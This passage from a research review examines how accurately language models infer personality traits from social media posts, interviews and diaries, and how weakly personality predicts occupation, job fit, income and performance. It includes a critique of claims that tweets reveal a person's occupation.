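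Within each gender, however, the correlations with questionnaire scores were about the same, so the models ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women. Men would still be at a disadvantage in a mixed pool of applicants. If an employer set a minimum agreeableness rating that half the women reached, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations would mean that only about 18% of men reached it, assuming bell curves with the same spread. With questionnaire scores, about 44% of men would reach the equivalent minimum.

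Peters and Matz could not determine the cause. The models may have absorbed stereotypes from their training text, or women may write more warmly on Facebook than men with the same questionnaire scores.

The results for age were less consistent. Peters and Matz split the sample at the median age. The average age was only 24, so the "older" half included many people in their twenties. Both models rated this half as more conscientious and less neurotic, which matched the questionnaire scores. They also rated it as more agreeable, which the scores did not support. GPT-3.5's errors for older users were larger on openness and conscientiousness and smaller on agreeableness. The size of GPT-4's errors did not differ by age.

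### Later tests on posts

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on two older collections of text. One contains essays by 2,347 psychology students who wrote down whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. The other contains tweets from 294 users of Twitter (now X), most of whom contributed 100 posts. The best correlations were between .25 and .29. On the tweets, ratings of neuroticism and conscientiousness were moderately accurate, but correlations for the other traits were lower, and sometimes negative for openness.

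GPT-4o's openness ratings were nevertheless close to the questionnaire scores, because most of the Twitter users had rated themselves as open to new experience and the model gave nearly everyone a positive score. Piastra and Catellani warn that a study reporting only average error would have missed the failure.

They also asked the model to rate its confidence in each rating from 0 to 1, but these values did not identify the ratings that users should ignore. The model reported more confidence when it gave someone a higher rating on a trait such as openness or agreeableness, but those ratings were no more accurate. When Piastra and Catellani gradually reduced the number of tweets per person, the correlations fell towards zero, while the stated confidence fell only somewhat and stayed fairly high. A user who pastes in a handful of posts will therefore get scores that are based on almost no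 information but reported with fairly high confidence.

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) used more recent posts, written by 1,214 Italian Facebook users between 2016 and 2018. They asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate each person on the five traits, giving the models descriptions of the traits and one year of the person's activity at a time. They requested each rating ten times. The correlations in the table use ratings averaged over both models and both years.

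| Study and model | Open. | Consc. | Extrav. | Agree. | Neurot. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz: GPT-3.5 | .28 | .22 | .29 | .30 | .26 |
| Peters and Matz: GPT-4 | .33 | .26 | .32 | .32 | .29 |
| Marengo and colleagues: GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | .20 | .17 | .23 | .14 | .13 |
| Marengo and colleagues: the same, corrected for questionnaire error | .31 | .23 | .27 | .24 | .18 |

The abstract gives only the corrected figures, which estimate how well the ratings would agree with a perfectly reliable questionnaire. The uncorrected figures should be compared with those of Peters and Matz. They are lower than Peters and Matz's partly because the Italian questionnaire had only two questions per trait. The models also had less to read, with an average of 94 Facebook entries per person over two years, some of which were only descriptions of shared content.

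For conscientiousness, the combined ratings missed people's own scores by an average of 2.01 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.05 for numbers picked at random. The error was this large because the models rated nearly everyone too low, though they still ranked people slightly better than chance.

GPT-4o also rated conscientiousness inconsistently. A single rating had a reliability of .64 to .70, below the .80 that textbooks accept even for comparing groups. A single Gemini rating had a reliability of about .90, and averaging ten ratings raised reliability above .94 for both models.

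In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and four small open models student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit comments, and asked a yes-or-no question about each of the writer's traits. Adding detailed trait descriptions to the prompt reduced the number of unusable answers but made the models answer yes too often. GPT-4 frequently declined to answer. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and none beat the best earlier systems. But half of the Reddit texts were 25 words or shorter, so poor results on those were to be expected.

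All the models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. No published study appears to have tested a model released in 2025 or 2026 on people's everyday social media posts and compared its ratings with their questionnaire scores. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still relies on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in its description of zero-shot ratings of such posts. Newer models may do better, but moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised the average correlation by only .04.

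### Interviews and diaries

In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on transcripts of interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent events in their lives. They analysed the 518 people with complete ten-item questionnaires. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 words, close to the amount of text that Peters and Matz had for each Facebook user. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, rated each transcript. Their ratings did not correlate above .25 with the questionnaire scores for any trait, and telling the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

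One interview suggests a reason. A student described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends, and the model rated the student's extraversion at 4.5 out of 5, compared with the student's own score of 2. The model had treated an unusually sociable week as evidence of a sociable person. Psychologists distinguish temporary states from traits, and an account of a single week contains a lot of information about states. This should be less of a problem with a timeline covering several years, although people may post mostly about unusual weeks.

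Zhu and colleagues also varied how much of each interview they gave GPT-4.1 mini. With the first 100 words, most correlations were below .06. Correlations were highest with 1,000 words, at about .22 for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and adding the remaining 2,000 words did not raise them.

In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, a follow-up on the same interviews, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) compared zero-shot ratings with models trained for the task. One method was ridge regression on embeddings from a recent OpenAI model. Another was fine-tuning, which meant training a language model further on about 414 transcripts paired with questionnaire scores. They tested the trained models on the remaining 104 or so people and fine-tuned twice to see whether the result would repeat.

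| Method | Open. | Consc. | Extrav. | Agree. | Neurot. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | −.03 | .16 | −.09 | .07 | −.03 |
| Embeddings with ridge regression | .06 | .57 | .25 | .53 | .25 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, first run | −.09 | .69 | .39 | .63 | .42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned, second run | −.14 | .72 | .17 | .63 | .40 |

The correlation of .72 for conscientiousness is about twice what trained models achieve on Facebook, where they learned from far more people, but it may partly reflect differences between groups in the sample. The sample combines firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and interviewers asked these groups different questions. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, a model can score well by recognising a firefighter's transcript, without detecting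 any differences among firefighters. A simpler model reached .58 on conscientiousness after training on 82 people and did worse with 414. Zhu and colleagues suggest this happened because they had not tuned that model's penalty on large weights, but the pattern would also fit a model relying on an easy cue such as group membership. Testing the models within each group would help settle the question.

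In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) report much better zero-shot results. They gave seven commercial models transcripts of people saying whatever came to mind, or of daily video diaries. The models' ratings agreed with self-reports at least as well as several established benchmarks, including ratings by people who know the person and predictions by models trained for the task. The average of the models' ratings agreed best with self-reports. The ratings also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which makes it less likely that the models only reproduced how people answer questionnaires.

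*Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, suggests that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do. The release acknowledges that the researchers did not test the models against the participants' friends or relatives. The benchmark for human judges came from other research. The study had just over 160 participants, and the researchers did not examine differences by age, gender or race.

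Several differences could explain why Wright's group succeeded where Zhu's failed. The diarists spoke for a minute a day for about two weeks, according to *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a later study of the same people. One eventful day affects two weeks of entries less than it affects a single interview. Wright and colleagues also combined seven models, whereas Zhu's group used small or mid-sized ones and evaluated each separately. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the text may explain the difference, since their interviewers asked set questions while Wright's participants talked freely.

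### Whether the limit is the model or the text

For social media posts, most of the evidence suggests that the text limits accuracy more than the model does. GPT-4's accuracy on Facebook updates was within about .07 of that of Park's trained model, so training on thousands of questionnaires adds only a little. Different language models' ratings also match each other far more closely than they match self-reports. In the Italian study, GPT-4o's and Gemini's extraversion ratings correlated at .83 with each other, but the average of their ratings correlated at only .23 with self-reports. The two models pick up much the same cues, which are only weakly related to how people describe themselves. A better model might predict self-reports more accurately from the same posts, but probably not by much.

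A 2024 experiment by Peters, Cerf and Matz, summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, gives more direct evidence because it varied the text while keeping the same model. In it, 600 Americans chatted with GPT-4, which then rated their personalities. The ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at about .44 on average when the chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, and were least accurate when it acted as an ordinary assistant. People reveal less about their traits when asking for help with a task than when answering questions about themselves, and social media posts are probably closer to requests for help.

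Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, found the same with written answers. Questions designed to bring out a particular trait worked better than general ones because the answers contained more relevant information. Zero-shot ratings agreed least with self-reports and fine-tuned models agreed most, although every method showed some validity. When Chawota and colleagues trained models to predict evaluations of the answers instead of the writers' self-reports, the average correlation rose to .83. Models can therefore learn to judge written answers quite accurately, but those answers are an incomplete guide to how writers see themselves.

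Zero-shot models may not yet extract everything a human reader can. Di Cursi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Derner and colleagues in which 155 Czechs each wrote four short letters, including a cover letter for a job. Outside raters and the writers' partners both judged the writers' personalities better than GPT-4, which often gave high trait ratings and rarely low ones. The outside raters' advantage suggests that the model missed or misread some of what the letters contained, because these raters, unlike the partners, did not have years of other evidence.

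Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, went furthest in collecting text for the purpose. Each participant had 20 short conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, four per trait. Correlations between the ratings and a 50-item questionnaire ranged from .38 for agreeableness to .58 for extraversion. With only 33 participants, the true correlation for extraversion could be from about .30 to .77. One opening question asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after a tiring day. This is close to a questionnaire item on extraversion, so people who answer it are already partly rating themselves.

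## What questionnaires show about personality, occupation and job performance

If posts help with career advice only by revealing traits, they can't help more than an accurate measure of those traits would. Psychologists have studied that limit by giving questionnaires to people in many occupations and comparing the scores with pay, job satisfaction and supervisors' ratings. Occupations differ in their average traits, often in the ways people expect, but nearly all of the variation is between people who do the same job. Even with accurate trait scores, an adviser would know little about which occupation would suit a particular person.

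### Average traits in 263 occupations

The most detailed comparison, *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus, 2024), used data from 68,540 members of the Estonian Biobank, who answered 198 personality questions online and wrote down their job titles. The researchers grouped the titles into occupations and kept the 263 that had at least 25 people. They scored the Big Five from 60 of the questions, adjusted the scores for age and gender, and scaled them to an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

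They then calculated what share of the variance in each trait lies between occupations:

η² = variance of the occupational averages / variance of all individual scores

Each occupation counts in proportion to its number of people. η² would be 100% if people in the same occupation always had the same score, and 0% if all occupations had the same average.

| Trait | Variance between occupations | Highest average | Lowest average |
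|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7% | Visual artists (58.5) | Crane and hoist operators (44.0) |
| Extraversion | 4% | Advertising and public relations managers (55.1) | Electronics engineers (42.0) |
| Neuroticism | 3% | Actors (57.9) | Database and network specialists (45.2) |
| Agreeableness | 2% | Electronics engineers (55.7) | Sales workers, type unspecified (46.7) |
| Conscientiousness | 2% | Ships' engineers (53.9) | Visual artists (45.6) |

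With this many people and occupations, chance alone would produce an η² of about 0.4%, so the differences are real. Shares of variance can make an effect look smaller than it is. A share of 7% corresponds to a correlation of .26, and 2% to one of .14. Gender accounts for a similar share of the variance in the Big Five, about 1% to 6%.

A partner, relative or friend also rated 19,989 of the participants. The occupational averages from these ratings correlated with those from self-reports, from .63 for agreeableness to .90 for openness, so the differences between occupations do not come only from how people like to describe themselves. Anni and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier British study by Wolfram. After adjustment for age and gender, the rankings of the 217 occupations in both studies correlated at .63 for openness but only .25 for agreeableness.

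The rankings of individual occupations are less reliable, especially for those with few respondents. The Estonian sample had only 50 electronics engineers, who ranked as the most agreeable of all 263 groups. In the British data, electrical engineers were among the least agreeable.

Some single questions separated occupations better than any of the Big Five did. Occupation accounted for 12% of the variance in "Want to be in charge" and 9% in "Need a creative outlet". These questions are close to measures of interests, and some answers may simply describe the job a person already has, such as a manager saying she wants to be in charge. Occupation also accounted for 6% of the variance in "Have a rich vocabulary", on which writers and journalists scored highest. Kulkarni and colleagues predicted this item from Facebook language better than any other questionnaire item, so posts may reveal an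 occupation partly through the same cues that reveal openness.

### How much people in one occupation vary

If 7% of the variance in openness lies between occupations, 93% lies within them. The typical standard deviation within an occupation is then √.93, or 96%, of the standard deviation in the whole sample. For conscientiousness it is 99%, so a group of accountants would vary in conscientiousness almost as much as a group of people from every occupation.

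Only the most extreme pairs of occupations are easy to tell apart by personality scores. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen visual artist would be more open than a randomly chosen crane operator about 87% of the time. A sales and marketing manager would be more extraverted than a software developer about 74% of the time, even though their occupations are near the ends of the scale. For two ordinary occupations, the person from the one with the higher average would score higher only about 59% of the time for openness and 55% for conscientiousness, compared with 50% by chance.

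Many occupations have no distinctive personality profile. Anni and colleagues found that 57% of the 263 occupations had averages within 0.3 standard deviations of the general average on all five traits. Most people also score near the average on most traits, so an adviser who matches profiles will often find that an ordinary client resembles the workers in a hundred occupations about equally well. Anni and colleagues suggest using profiles more modestly, to warn people with unusual ones about jobs that may not suit them.

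### Fit and income

In *Uncovering the Power of Personality to Shape Income*, Denissen, Bleidorn and Hennecke (2018) examined whether people whose personalities fit their jobs earn more. They used a representative German survey that included 8,458 full-time employees, who answered 15 questions about their personalities. Two psychologists from the German employment agency answered the same questions about the ideal worker in each of 176 jobs, so employees and jobs could be compared on the same scale.

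Subtracting one score from the other would hide whether too much of a trait is as costly as too little. The researchers therefore fitted a curved surface to income, adjusted for education, hours, experience and other factors:

income = b₀ + b₁P + b₂D + b₃P² + b₄PD + b₅D²

P is the person's trait score and D is the level the job demands, with zero in the middle of both scales. To see what mismatch does, set D = −P, so that person and job move apart in opposite directions. The equation becomes

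income = b₀ + (b₁ − b₂)P + (b₃ − b₄ + b₅)P²

If the last bracket is negative, income falls as the mismatch grows in either direction. The bracket was clearly negative for agreeableness and openness. It was also negative for extraversion, but chance could explain that result.

Denissen and colleagues also compared the incomes of people who scored in the middle range on both a trait and their job's demand for it with the incomes of people who had a low trait score in a high-demand job or a high score in a low-demand job. The first group earned €3,935 a year more for agreeableness, €3,231 more for openness and €2,191 more for extraversion, which is between 6% and 10% of the average income of €39,060. There was no bonus for conscientiousness.

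The 10% figure compares average people in average jobs with people in extremely mismatched jobs. Most workers are in neither group, so the figure is not the raise a person could expect from switching to a well-matched job. Part of it also has little to do with fit, because much of the bonus for agreeableness reflects low pay among very agreeable people in jobs that demanded little agreeableness. They earned €5,820 less than the middle group, while disagreeable people in jobs that demanded a lot of agreeableness earned only €2,052 less.

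The ideal profiles are also open to question. The psychologists wanted more emotional stability than most workers have. They rated the demand for it at 5.6 on average on a seven-point scale, while workers rated themselves at 4.3 on average. The psychologists' ratings for conscientiousness were unreliable, partly because one of them had difficulty with the item "does a thorough job", so the lack of a bonus for fit on conscientiousness is only weak evidence that such fit does not matter.

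### Fit, satisfaction and staying in the job

*Personality-job fit in terms of the Big Five across the professional lifespan* (Juchem, Denissen and Asselmann, 2026) again compared German workers' traits with experts' ratings of their occupations, this time in larger samples of 18,712 to 30,883 people. It found no significant benefit from an exact match for well-being or for staying in the occupation. However, extraverted and open people felt better and were less likely to leave when their work strongly demanded those traits.

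That result supports different advice from the usual matching of people to jobs. Under a matching theory, a very sociable person should be worse off than a moderately sociable one in a job that calls for moderate sociability. Juchem and colleagues' results suggest only that sociability is more of an advantage in some jobs than in others. A program that recommends the occupation whose average profile is closest to the user's relies on the matching theory, which found little support in these results.

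*Isiksuslik sobivus ametigrupiga toorahulolu ja pysimissoov* (Kalda, 2026), an Estonian student research paper, compared the personalities of 2,864 workers with the average profiles of their 57 occupational groups. Resemblance in agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated with job satisfaction at only .06 and .07 in absolute value, and resemblance was not significantly associated with intending to stay with the employer.

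Other German evidence does link misfit to leaving. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) followed workers from 2005 to 2017 and found that those who were less like others in their occupation were more likely to leave it. This need not contradict Juchem and colleagues, who compared workers with an expert's ideal rather than with their fellow workers. Someone may do the work well and still leave because they have little in common with the people around them.

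Anni and colleagues cite several meta-analyses in which workers whose interests fit their jobs better tended to be more satisfied, perform better and stay longer. The link with satisfaction is slight, according to the University of Houston's account of one of these analyses. The link with performance is stronger. A 2017 meta-analysis by Nye and colleagues found an average correlation of about .17 between interest fit and job performance, before statistical corrections.

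### How well traits predict job performance

Researchers have pooled studies of personality and job performance for decades. According to Rossetti and colleagues, Barrick and Mount found in 1991 that extraversion predicted performance in management and sales but not in engineering or production work. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between conscientiousness and performance at .31 in a 1998 paper that remained the standard summary for years.

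Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) lowered that estimate to .19 in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*. They combined four sets of results from three large meta-analyses and corrected them for error in supervisors' ratings, since two supervisors often rate the same worker differently. They assumed a reliability of .60 for a single supervisor's rating, and correcting for this raises an observed correlation of .12 to about .15.

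The table shows their estimates beside the Estonian results. The last column covers questionnaires specifically about behaviour at work, for example those that add "at work" to each question.

| Trait | Variance between occupations | Correlation with performance | Correlation with performance, questions about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 7% | .05 | .12 |
| Extraversion | 4% | .10 | .21 |
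| Emotional stability | 3% | .09 | .23 |
| Agreeableness | 2% | .10 | .19 |
| Conscientiousness | 2% | .19 | .25 |

Openness differs most between occupations but is the worst predictor of performance, while conscientiousness is the best predictor but hardly differs between occupations. Anni and colleagues suggest that employers everywhere want conscientious people, which would explain both findings about conscientiousness. It would also make the trait a poor guide to choosing an occupation, because a trait that helps about equally in accounting and nursing gives an adviser no reason to recommend one over the other. Barrick and Mount's result for extraversion is more useful here because it shows that the trait predicts performance in some jobs but not in others.

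Employers choosing among applicants for one job do not face that problem, but conscientiousness is still a weak predictor of performance at the revised correlation of .19. An applicant in the top third for conscientiousness has about a 41% chance of being in the top third for performance, down from the 44% that Mõttus calculated for a correlation of .25. If a text-based score correlates at .35 with the questionnaire and adds no other information about performance, its expected correlation with performance is only .07.

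People behave differently at work and at home, and questions about work predict job performance better than general ones do (see the last column of the table). This is a further difficulty for social media, because most personal posts are about life outside work. A program that reads them is therefore closer to a general questionnaire than to one about work.

Several other methods also predict job performance better than general personality questionnaires do. Sackett and colleagues estimate a correlation of .42 for structured interviews (in which every applicant gets the same questions), .40 for tests of job knowledge and .33 for samples of the work itself. Their corrected estimate for interests that match the job is .24, higher than for any general Big Five score.

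Some researchers think the new estimates are too low, and the dispute is about range restriction. Employers have already screened out some applicants, so the workers in a study may vary less on a trait than the original applicants did, which lowers the correlation. Earlier analysts raised their estimates to compensate, often by a lot. Sackett and colleagues argue that most studies tested existing workers hired by some other method, so the restriction was slight and a correction was usually unwarranted. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) challenge that reasoning in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*.

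The outcome matters a good deal for intelligence tests but much less for personality tests. The estimate for conscientiousness fell from .31 to .19 mainly because newer meta-analyses found weaker relationships. Sackett and colleagues recalculated their estimates on the assumption that employers had hired only 5% of applicants, using a method that correlated at .50 with the test. No estimate rose by more than .04, so the figure for conscientiousness would be at most .23.

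An average correlation can also hide differences between jobs and employers. Sackett and colleagues emphasise this variation in a follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. A trait may predict performance better or worse than average in a particular employer's jobs, but the employer needs its own performance records to find out.

### Holding a job and suiting it

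Of the 263 Estonian occupations, mail carriers and sorting clerks scored highest on the statement "Tend to feel very hopeless", and psychologists were among the ten least conscientious groups. A program that recommends occupations by matching people to workers with similar personalities would therefore count hopelessness in favour of delivering mail and low conscientiousness in favour of becoming a psychologist, although neither trait is a good reason to recommend the job.

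People end up in jobs for many reasons other than suitability. Anni and colleagues mention family tradition, health, ability, outside constraints and chance. Pay, the cost of training, the jobs available nearby and discrimination also affect who gets in. These factors need not involve personality, but they can create differences in average traits between occupations. Occupation accounted for 7% of the variance in neuroticism before the researchers adjusted for age and gender and 3% afterwards, so more than half of the apparent difference came from the mix of ages and genders in each occupation. Women score higher on neuroticism on average, so a program using the unadjusted averages would tend to steer them away from jobs that men have dominated, whatever the reason men dominated them.

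Employers' beliefs about who suits a job also affect the average personality scores of people in that job. The Estonian Flight Academy screens applicants for stress tolerance, and Estonian pilots have low neuroticism scores. The screening may well be sensible, but we can't tell that from the pilots' scores. If estate agencies hired only outgoing people, estate agents would be outgoing on average even if quiet people sold just as many houses.

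The average traits of workers also differ from the qualities rated as important for their jobs. Anni and colleagues compared their results with O*NET, a US government database in which workers or experts rate how important various qualities are in each occupation. Across 213 occupations, average conscientiousness correlated at only .18 with the rated importance of dependability and .08 with that of attention to detail. The correlations may be low because the ratings are poor, since each typically comes from a few dozen people, or because all jobs need these qualities to a similar degree. Software could give an adviser quite different recommendations depending on whether it compares clients with actual workers or with the O*NET ratings.

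Jobs may also change the people who do them. Rossetti and colleagues found that similar people join similar occupations and that people who stay in similar occupations become more alike. Some of what looks like aptitude in experienced workers may therefore have developed on the job, so a beginner could lack it and still do well. Anni and colleagues doubt that this effect is large, because most life experiences change personality only modestly.

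Personality is less settled in young people, who most often need career advice. *Personality Changes Predict Early Career Outcomes* reports on two Icelandic samples, of 485 and 1,290 people, followed from about age 17 to 29. Changes in their personality over those years predicted career outcomes beyond what their original scores did, and growth in emotional stability was among the strongest predictors, including of income. A score taken at 17 can't capture these later changes, whether they led to better jobs or resulted from them.

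Anni and colleagues propose building occupational profiles from people who are satisfied with their jobs and have held them for a long time. A profile of teachers would then exclude unhappy teachers, but it would still miss people who would have enjoyed teaching and never had the chance. It would also include traits that teachers acquired at work. A better test would measure people's traits before they start work, then record everyone's job satisfaction, performance and tenure, including those of people who leave.

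## Predicting a person's occupation from tweets

Even accurate questionnaire scores are a poor guide to a person's occupation, because people in the same job differ almost as much as people in general. Kern and colleagues nevertheless predicted which of ten occupations a Twitter user had with more than 70% accuracy, using trait and value scores that software computed from the user's tweets. They propose using such scores to match people to their "ideal jobs". But personality is probably not the main reason the prediction works. People tweet about their work, so the scores can reflect what they write about as well as their personality.

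### From job titles to scores

Kern and colleagues took 15,000 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, found 1.5 million English-speaking Twitter users who gave one of them in their profiles, and collected each user's latest 200 tweets. IBM's commercial service, Watson Personality Insights, could score 128,279 of these people, in 3,513 occupations.

The service gave each user a score on the Big Five and on five of Schwartz's values: helping others, tradition, excitement, taking pleasure in life and achieving success. The scores are percentiles, so a user with .649 for extraversion ranks above about 65% of IBM's reference population. *Watson Personality Insights*, a page of links for users, lists the 2017 paper by Arnoux and colleagues as the science behind the service. The predictions of the model in that paper correlated with questionnaire scores at .33 on average.

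Nobody in the study answered a personality questionnaire or reported how much they liked their job. The only evidence of job performance was the rankings of professional tennis players and the activity of some programmers.

### Tennis professionals and programmers

Before using the full sample, Kern and colleagues compared 1,035 people in nine occupations, many of them from public lists such as the world tennis rankings. Programmers and leading chemists tended to score high on openness and low on agreeableness and conscientiousness. Tennis professionals had the opposite pattern, while librarians and doctors had mixed profiles.

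Kern and colleagues then looked at 621 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The top group had made more than 500 contributions and had more than 1,000 followers. A middle group also had more than 1,000 followers but only 200 to 500 contributions, and the "mainstream" group had fewer than 200 contributions and fewer than 1,000 followers. The top group had the most distinctive scores, while mainstream developers scored close to the average of all 128,279 users. They conclude that an occupation's profile is clearest among its most successful members.

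The same pattern could arise without any difference in personality. A programmer with a large following has good reason to announce software and discuss bugs on Twitter, while a less prominent one may tweet mostly about other things. Tennis stars write partly for fans and sponsors, so thanking people is almost part of their job, which may raise their agreeableness scores. The top programmers' low conscientiousness scores are also hard to take literally, since making more than 500 contributions requires persistence.

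### A map of 1,227 occupations

Kern and colleagues next compared whole occupations. They kept the 1,227 that had at least 50 users each and took the median of each of the ten scores within each occupation. The distance between two occupations, u and v, is

distance = √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the ten scores. An algorithm sorted the occupations into 20 clusters, a number the researchers set, each built around its most central occupation. They then drew the result as a two-dimensional map.

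Many clusters resembled the groups in the official US classification of occupations, with software and science jobs in one area and music, fashion, arts and education in another. Kern and colleagues take this as evidence that the map is valid. But a map of tweet topics would look much the same, because web developers and software programmers write about similar things.

Some of the groupings were unexpected. Nurse managers clustered with campaigners and box office managers instead of medical occupations, which the researchers explain by the need to deal with many different people under stress. In *Robot career advisor*, a newspaper-style account of the study, Kern, Rizoiu and McCarthy (2019) report that cartographers, grain farmers and geologists clustered together and resembled many technology workers. The paper suggests that departures from the official classification may show how occupations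 are changing.

Chance could also explain the odd placements. With only 50 users in an occupation, random sampling typically shifts a median by about 0.18 standard deviations. In the Estonian questionnaire data, a typical occupation's average differs from the general average by a similar amount, about 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations depending on the trait. The researchers could test whether chance is responsible by splitting each occupation's users into two random groups and building a map from each. If grain farmers appeared near programmers on only one map, chance would be enough to explain the placement.

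### Choosing among ten occupations

To test predictions for individuals, Kern and colleagues drew 955 people at random from each of ten common occupations: teacher, school principal, superintendent, software engineer, data scientist, executive chef, athletics director, campaigner, manufacturer and agent. They trained five standard classification methods on nine tenths of them and tested the methods on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had a prediction for everyone.

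All five methods were right more than 70% of the time. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees that each correct errors left by earlier ones, was the most accurate. The five traits predicted occupation slightly better than the five values, and using both raised accuracy by almost 10%.

The classifier often confused school principals with superintendents (who run school districts in the United States), and data scientists with software engineers. It also mistook principals for teachers more often than teachers for principals. The researchers point out that most principals were once teachers, while few teachers become principals. They find the errors reassuring, because a wrongly recommended job would still require similar skills. A classifier that recognises subject matter would also be expected to make these errors, since principals, superintendents and teachers all tweet about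 schools.

Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a co-author of the study, described the result more broadly in Nautilus' *Scientists Can Predict Your Job By Your Social-Media Personality*. He said that, given only a random personality profile, the team could correctly guess the person's profession in three cases out of four. His claim holds only if the person works in one of the ten occupations and all ten are equally common. A career adviser has hundreds of occupations to consider, and accuracy normally falls as the number of choices grows.

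### Predictions made directly from words

Earlier researchers had predicted occupations from tweets without computing trait scores first. Preoţiuc-Pietro, Lampos and Aletras (2015), in *An analysis of the user occupational class through Twitter content*, studied 5,191 users and nearly 11 million tweets. They sorted users into the nine major groups of the British government's occupational classification, which range from managers to elementary occupations such as shelf stacking. They found accounts by searching profiles for job titles, then checked them by hand and removed about half, including those of companies and of people whose description did not show that they had the job. They left the profile text out of the model because they had used it to find the users.

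The study's best model counted how often each person used words from 200 clusters of related words. It chose the right occupational group for 52.7% of people, compared with 34.4% for always choosing the largest group. Account statistics such as the number of followers or tweets per day did no better than that baseline. Several of the most useful clusters covered subjects related to particular jobs, such as art, health, higher education and software. Others reflected leisure or writing style. For example, people in lower-skilled jobs used more stretched-out words like "yayyyy".

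In *What the Language You Tweet Says About Your Occupation*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2016) found 9,800 people who had linked their Twitter and LinkedIn accounts. They grouped these people by the skills that other LinkedIn users had endorsed, rather than by self-described job titles. This produced eight job types. Someone could belong partly to several, so they tested prediction only on people who belonged overwhelmingly to one.

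For most job types, the words most strongly associated with the job named the job itself or its tools. Editors and writers used "editors", "journalist", "writer" and "reporter". For software engineers, the researchers found no non-technical terms among the top 200. Office clerks were the exception, with phrases such as "my life" and "woke up". They were also the hardest group to identify, which suggests that predictions for the other groups relied heavily on job words.

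The table compares the results with the score from guessing. The figure for Hu and colleagues is an F-score, which combines the share of people in a job whom the classifier identifies with the share of its identifications that are correct. Their test compared people in one job with an equal number drawn from the other seven, which makes it much easier than choosing among all eight.

| Study | Task | Result | Baseline |
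|---|---|---|---|
| Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues | 9 broad groups | 52.7% | 34.4% (largest group) |
| Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues | 22 narrower groups | 33.9% | 15.6% (largest group) |
| Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues | 55 still narrower groups | 29.2% | 3.4% (largest group) |
| Hu and colleagues | One job against a mixture of others | F-score of .78 | 50% correct by guessing |
| Kern and colleagues | 10 specific occupations | Over 70% | 10% (guessing) |

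*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) rejects machine-learned occupation prediction as unsatisfactory, citing an accuracy of about 50% among nine classes. It instead takes occupations from keywords in users' profiles.

Ten trait and value scores did better than the words themselves, but on a different task. Scores computed from tweets cannot contain more information about a job than the tweets do. The British "professional" group combines doctors with engineers, while Kern and colleagues used specific job titles and had about 860 training examples of each. Their labels may also have made the task easier, because a search for "manufacturer" is likely to find companies as well as people, and a company's promotional tweets are easy to distinguish from a teacher's.

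### How far apart the occupations would have to be

A short calculation, which does not appear in any of these papers, shows why personality is an unlikely explanation for 70% accuracy. Suppose two equally large occupations have bell-shaped distributions of one score, with the same spread and with means d standard deviations apart. The best way to tell their members apart is to cut the scale halfway between the two means. Each mean is then d/2 from the cut, so the share of each group on the correct side is

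accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If d is 0.5, which would be a large difference between occupations on a questionnaire, accuracy is 60%. To reach 70%, d must be about 1.05.

The next table extends the calculation to the harder task of choosing among ten occupations. The calculation treats the scores as unrelated and every pair of occupations as equally far apart, with distance measured across all the scores together.

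| Distance between average profiles (standard deviations) | Correct, choosing between 2 | Correct, choosing among 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 62% | 18% |
| 1.05 | 70% | 26% |
| 2.95 | 93% | 70% |

In the Estonian questionnaire data, occupation accounts for 2% to 7% of the variance in each trait. Two typical occupations are therefore about 0.6 standard deviations apart on all five traits combined, and a classifier using questionnaire scores would pick the correct one of ten such occupations about 18% of the time. If the classifier instead used text-based scores that correlated at .33 with the questionnaire scores and differed between occupations only because of the traits, the distance would shrink to about 0.2 standard deviations and the accuracy to 12%.

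These figures are approximate. The ten Twitter occupations may be more distinctive than average, although three are in schools and two involve programming. The value scores add some information, and differences in age and gender, which the Estonian figures exclude, would add more. Even so, the distance would have to be about fifteen times as large to raise accuracy from 12% to 70%, so most of the difference between occupations in the Watson scores must come from something other than the personality differences that questionnaires detect.

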